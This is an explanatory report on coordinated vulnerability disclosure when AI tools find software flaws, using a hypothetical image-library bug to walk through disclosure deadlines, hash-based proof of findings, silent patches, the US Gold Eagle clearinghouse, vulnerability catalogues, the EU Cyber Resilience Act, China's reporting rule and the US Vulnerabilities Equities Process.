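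**Publishing a flaw without a fix** is clearly right if attackers are already using it or someone else has published it, because secrecy then protects nobody. It is also right if the project is abandoned, because users otherwise won't know to remove the software. When maintainers don't answer, the company should first try a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Anthropic does this after 30 days, and from January will do it after 15 days.

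A maintainer who is working on the repair but needs another ten days is the hard case. If nobody else has reported the flaw, the company should wait to publish. A third extension for a vendor with a thousand engineers would be harder to justify. Publishing on day 30 would be even harder to justify when a power station's control system needs months of testing, so Anthropic's exception for critical infrastructure is sensible.

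Its new policy also excludes findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. This avoids the nuisance of publishing thousands of unchecked claims on a fixed date, but it means that any real flaw among them has no publication deadline.

### How a published hash proves a finding

If the company wants to show that it found the width flaw in November without revealing what the flaw is, it can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a document. Changing even one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the text.

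Anthropic uses a hash function called SHA-3-512, whose codes are 128 characters long when written in the usual notation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a file with the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the proof of concept. The file follows strict rules about order and spacing, so that the same content always gives the same code.
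2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes only that and a date. One entry of 1 November 2026 begins 7a7d464d009b.
3. After it has told the maintainer, it adds the finding's status and any severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the identifier, project and type of flaw, and normally the file.
4. Anyone can download the file, calculate its hash and compare the two codes. If they match, Anthropic must have had exactly this text when it published the hash, because finding a second text with the same code would take longer than any computer could manage.

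The file's contents have to be hard to guess. If it contained only the words "Framelet: image width overflow", an attacker could hash the same phrase with thousands of library names until one matched. A long description and an exact creation time prevent this.

The date is weaker evidence than the text, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk, months apart. An outsider can be sure only that the hash existed by the day someone independent saved a copy of the page. A finder who wants a firm date should therefore post the hash somewhere outside its own control, such as a public mailing list.

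A hash also doesn't show that Anthropic was the first to find a flaw, since an earlier finder may have published nothing. But it lets outsiders check on Anthropic. The company never removes hashes, even for findings it withdraws, so it can't quietly drop its mistakes from the list. The dates also let Garrity count the overdue findings in June without knowing what any of them were.

### Fixing a flaw silently

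Framelet's volunteers could release the repair with a note that says "better handling of large images" and never mention security, as some maintainers do. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. In May, 10 of the 75 serious flaws they had patched had no advisory, though some may have received one later. Anthropic has to use Claude to look for unannounced patches, and expects to miss a few.

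Maintainers have understandable reasons for not publishing an advisory. It takes time to write, attracts questions, and seems to invite attackers. Maintainers may also consider the flaw an ordinary bug, as curl's team often does, and if they honestly think so, they have no vulnerability to announce.

Staying silent about a real vulnerability, though, now hides very little from attackers, who can have a model read every change to a popular library and pick out the ones that look like security repairs. The hospital's tools search for CVE identifiers, so they would find nothing. The server company might put off installing a release about "large images" until its next update in spring, and anyone who maintains an older version of Framelet wouldn't know to copy the repair. If attackers had already used the flaw, the hospital would have no reason to look for them.

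Customers of an online service don't have to install anything when the company fixes a flaw, but if it doesn't tell them about the flaw, they lose the chance to check whether anyone read their data before the fix.

The volunteers can protect users without explaining the attack. They could announce two days ahead that a security release is coming, so that the server company has someone ready. On release day, they could publish the patch with an advisory that gives the affected versions, the severity and a way to block dangerous images, but withhold the doctored file. Writing the advisory would take perhaps one of their six hours that week.

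## What governments and public agencies require and coordinate

So far nobody has had to tell a government about the Framelet flaw. The researcher chose to write to the two volunteers, and they chose to publish an advisory. Public agencies can still affect what happens to the flaw, in five ways:

| Public role | Example | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports and passing them on | VINCE and Gold Eagle in the US | Nobody |
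| Keeping catalogues | CVE records, the US National Vulnerability Database, KEV | Nobody, though most scanners depend on them |
| Ordering fixes | CISA's Directive 26-04 | Civilian federal agencies |
| Requiring makers to report flaws | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, China's 2021 rule | Companies that sell products there |
| Deciding whether to keep a flaw secret for spying | The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Federal agencies that find one |

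CISA does the first three of these jobs and takes part in the fifth, so anyone who reports a flaw to a government has good reason to ask which other offices will see it.

### How Gold Eagle sorts reports

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse was to keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to join.

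The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together. According to the National Law Review, it feeds the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which CERT/CC has run at Carnegie Mellon University since 2020. CISA was already using VINCE for coordinated disclosure.

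If the researcher's AI tool finds the same width error in 30 image libraries and she sends all 30 reports to Gold Eagle, the software checks whether they are valid and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov. Each report that meets the conditions of CISA's disclosure programme then becomes a case in VINCE, where she, the library's maintainers and the companies that use it can work with a coordinator. The initial sorting is a new step before an established coordination procedure.

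CISA could hardly do that sorting by hand. Jay Gazlay of CISA said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI front end to pick out the ones that deserve attention (MeriTalk). At ten minutes each, a first reading of 200,000 reports would occupy about 18 people for a year.

That remark is also among the latest public information about Gold Eagle's progress. "Preparing" suggests that it had not yet handled anything like that number, and there seems to be no public tally of the flaws repaired through it. At the launch, the administration didn't say which agency ran it day to day, which companies had joined, or how it would protect and rank unpublished flaws. The law firm Foley Hoag lists these gaps on Mondaq and adds that Gold Eagle can't force anyone to repair a flaw. If Framelet's volunteers ignore a case in VINCE, the coordinator can eventually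 publish the flaw, as any finder could.

### Whether reports or repairs are the shortage

Most of the criticism is that the government is speeding up the wrong stage. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the programme "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He says every security team he has worked with already had more repairs to make than it could finish, and that federal agencies are missing mandatory deadlines for fixing known flaws listed in KEV.

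Gunter Ollmann of the security-testing company Cobalt agrees that finding flaws stopped being the hard part some time ago, but he welcomes the plan to coordinate scanning because analysts could spend the time they now spend on duplicates fixing flaws instead. In an invented example, the maintainers of various libraries receive 1,000 reports, of which 400 repeat others. Each duplicate takes an hour to recognise because two AI tools rarely describe a flaw in the same words, so coordination could save up to 400 hours. The other 600 reports take three hours each to check. Of these, 90 (15%, the same share as at curl) are real, and each takes 20 hours to fix.

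| Hours of maintainers' work | No sorting | Duplicates removed | Duplicates and false findings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising duplicates | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the rest | 1,800 | 1,800 | 270 |
| Repairing | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,600 | 2,070 |

Removing duplicates cuts the work by a tenth, while removing both duplicates and false findings cuts it by almost half. Validation therefore helps maintainers most, provided it is accurate. If it wrongly discards a tenth of the real vulnerabilities, maintainers never see nine of them. CISA should have people recheck a random sample of rejected reports and publish the results.

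The hospital gains almost nothing in any column, because it still has the same 90 repairs to install. Krell's objection is therefore strongest for operators, and Ollmann's reply for maintainers. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) similarly took a middle view, calling the government's promises overblown but saying they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

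The executive order gives the critics some support. It directed the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, but it has no matching clause for people who repair them. It does expand the government's hiring of security specialists, which may help federal agencies but not Framelet.

Too much coordination could also leave vulnerabilities undiscovered. If Gold Eagle had assigned curl to one AI company in August to avoid duplicate scanning, AISLE might never have found the six vulnerabilities that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had missed. Gold Eagle should count the duplicate reports it merges and prioritize flaws with many reports, because attackers can probably find those too.

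### Legal protection for people who share

A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to The Record. The act is usually called CISA 2015, but its name is unrelated to the agency's. It protects companies that share information about threats, including vulnerabilities, with the government or each other.

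Suppose the server company wants to warn a competitor that also builds Framelet into its products. Private talks between competitors can look like collusion, and the company's lawyers may worry that a customer will sue over what it says. The act protects the company against both kinds of claim, and it exempts information that companies share with the government from public-records requests.

These protections were due to end on 30 September 2026, but Congress renewed them in time, extending them to 11 December as part of a temporary budget. They had already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). On 1 December, IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that lawmakers had not yet agreed on what would follow that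 budget.

A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing act has support in both parties. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that clause (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't accept a long extension unless it also bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

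It isn't clear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing. That would hurt Gold Eagle more than his alliance, because a new clearinghouse depends on organisations that haven't shared before.

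VINCE would stay open if the law lapsed again. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a separate law that lets the agency receive reports of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The government could still accept the server company's report on 12 December, but the company would have less protection for sending it.

### The catalogues that tools look things up in

Once Framelet's flaw is public, the hospital's scanner learns about it from a catalogue. Two American ones matter most, and both have had trouble.

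MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the CVE programme with money from CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day, and CISA extended it for eleven months at the last moment. The programme carried on after the extension ended in March 2026, but CISA alone still pays for the identifiers that nearly every security tool in the world uses. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own database in May 2025, listing its own identifiers alongside the CVE ones. A second catalogue is a useful backup in case the CVE programme stops, as long as tools can match identifiers that refer to the same flaw.

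Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database traditionally added a severity score, the type of flaw and the names of affected products to each CVE record, using a standard naming format that programs can match. Since April 2026, NIST has no longer done this for every record. It gives priority to flaws listed in KEV and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical, and it has set aside most of the backlog from before March. Daniel blames a shortage of "staffing and dollars", though the rise in new records would have strained even a full staff.

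The missing details can mislead an automated tool. Suppose the hospital's scanner searches the database for flaws listed under Framelet's standard product name. If the record lacks that name, the search finds nothing and the scanner shows the server as clean. A language model could infer from the plain description that the flaw affects the hospital's version, though it might also match the description to a different package with a similar name. The hospital should find out whether its scanner distinguishes "no known flaws" from "no product data".

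To prevent some of this, Framelet's volunteers should supply the affected versions and a severity score when they request a CVE identifier. The numbering authority that issues the identifier can then include both when it publishes the record.

KEV deadlines bind only federal agencies. The electricity and medical rules apply to some private companies, but no American agency can order volunteers to write a patch.

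### The EU's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever they are based, to tell the authorities when attackers are using a flaw in their products. The act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirmed in mid-November that they were in force. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

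Suppose the server company also sells in Germany. At 4.30 pm on Friday 4 December, a German clinic phones to say that its server is sending scans to a strange address. By 6 pm an engineer is fairly sure that someone is exploiting the Framelet flaw. The company then has these deadlines, following ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Report | Due | In this case |
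|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 6 pm on Saturday 5 December |
| Full notification, with general information and a first assessment | 72 hours after becoming aware | 6 pm on Monday 7 December |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | 24 December, if the update is ready on the 10th |

The company files each report once, on a website that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA, to the national security response team in the company's home country, and to the teams in the other EU countries where the product is on sale. The company must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the full notification.

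The reporting period starts when a first assessment gives a "sufficient degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting the flaw, according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, a summary of the European Commission's guidance. The company can't wait for a full investigation, but it doesn't have to staff its phones at weekends. If the clinic's message had arrived on Saturday and nobody had seen it, the period would have started only when somebody saw it. The company must also warn affected customers promptly, though it may leave out technical details that would help attackers.

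The duty covers products that the company stopped supporting years ago, and flaws in components made by others, such as Framelet. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and most standalone online services. Framelet's volunteers don't sell anything, so they don't count as manufacturers. Foundations that support open-source projects have a lighter duty. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

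Companies don't have to report a flaw that nobody is exploiting, however severe it is. The researcher's original message would therefore not have required a report, and neither would forty findings from an AI scan. This keeps the number of reports manageable. Google counted about 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, although a flaw in a common component could produce a report from every company that uses it.

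There is little public evidence of how the first months went. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that ENISA's site was running by 14 September. Dan Jones of the security company Tanium writes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the September deadline "passed quietly". His main complaint is that the engineers who write the 24-hour notice often also have to find and repair the flaw. The early warning can be short, so it probably adds little work for a large company, but a manufacturer with three engineers will notice the extra work.

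Aurimas Bakas, the chief executive of Copla, thinks old products are more of a problem. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), he advises manufacturers to record every version still in use and who runs it, because they can't warn customers they don't know about. He also suggests checking whether the person on call this weekend can log in to ENISA's site from home.

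### A store of unpatched flaws

In October 2023, before the act passed, more than fifty security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government bodies would learn of flaws that had no patch, and that spies could misuse this information or criminals could steal it. If 27 national teams and ENISA each had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

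The final law partly addresses this concern. The team that receives a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, and ENISA says its platform has measures to protect confidentiality. The early warning also doesn't have to explain how the attack works. More importantly, the store holds only vulnerabilities that some attacker already has. A thief could still use them against new victims, which would be a real harm, but the store wouldn't contain most of the flaws in the world's software.

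The objection applies with more force to Gold Eagle, because hundreds of thousands of reports about flaws not yet exploited or repaired would be far more valuable to a thief than a short list of flaws already being exploited. The National Law Review considers the choice of Carnegie Mellon's institute as custodian deliberate, since the institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies. Those restrictions should reassure companies worried about competitors, but they don't make the reports harder to steal.

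### China's rule on reporting to the state

China's rule on vulnerabilities in network products has applied since 1 September 2021. It requires a maker to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in its product within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

| | EU | China | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An attacker is using the flaw | The maker learns of the flaw | The finder decides to send one |
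| Deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | None |
| Recipient | National response teams and ENISA | The industry ministry | CISA and its partners |

Under the rule, researchers also generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they can't give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. A researcher in Shanghai could write to Framelet's volunteers abroad but couldn't warn the hospital's server company, unless that company counted as the maker of the affected product.

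AI scanning can produce more findings than a manufacturer can check before the two-day reporting deadline. If a tool gives a Chinese manufacturer forty findings and an engineer needs three hours to check each one, the engineer can check about five in two working days. A cautious company would presumably report the rest unchecked, so the ministry would receive many false findings and a steady supply of real, unpatched flaws.

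Foreign researchers suspect that Chinese spies use that supply. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has publicly traced an attack to a compulsory report.

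The Chinese government expects to hear about vulnerabilities early. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell and reported it privately to the logging library's maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly. Alibaba didn't make the library, so the two-day reporting duty arguably didn't apply to it.

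### When the US government keeps a flaw

American agencies also look for flaws and sometimes want to use them against foreign targets instead of having them repaired. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds or buys a vulnerability not publicly known must submit it to a review board.

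Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense (now War). The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, handles the paperwork and is also one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret.

For Framelet, the board would ask how many people use the library, how hard the flaw is to exploit, whether someone else is likely to find it, and whether users would install a fix. It would weigh these against what the flaw could reveal about a foreign target and whether the agencies could get the same information another way. It would also consider the effect on American companies and allies. The members try to agree and vote if they can't. If they keep the flaw secret, they must review it every year.

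The NSA used a Windows flaw for years without telling Microsoft before someone stole and published the agency's attack code. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware used that code and disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the hospitals' slow patching contributed, but they would have had years instead of two months to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw at the start.

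Outsiders can't tell how often the board withholds a flaw, because that number is secret. In its first published count, the government reported that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years.

Nothing public shows that the board treats AI-found flaws differently, but their volume puts pressure on its process, since a board that discloses a few dozen flaws a year can't debate thousands. The order of 2 June makes such a volume more likely because AI companies can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If the NSA uses one of these models to look for flaws in common software, it could have a long list before the software's makers can run the same scan.

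Someone else is also now more likely to find the same flaw. Under the simple model used earlier for disclosure deadlines, if attackers need an average of two years to find a flaw, there is a 39% chance that one has found it by the board's first annual review. If the average is 180 days, the chance is 87%. A yearly review made some sense when rediscovery was slow, but a flaw that a cheap public AI model can find should either be reviewed every few weeks or not be kept secret.

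Finders also want to know whether their own reports can go to the board. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which predates Gold Eagle, rules this out for reports that CISA collects under its disclosure policy. This exemption should cover a case in VINCE, but it's less clear whether it covers a report that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the NSA helped to set up, has received but not yet passed on. The exemption means only that the board won't vote on keeping the flaw secret. It doesn't by itself stop an intelligence agency that sees the report from using the flaw until the patch is out.

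CISA could settle both points by publishing a rule against using reports to Gold Eagle for spying and a list of the offices that can read them. Until it does, the researcher can write to Framelet's volunteers first and involve the government only if they don't answer or too many companies need a warning at once.
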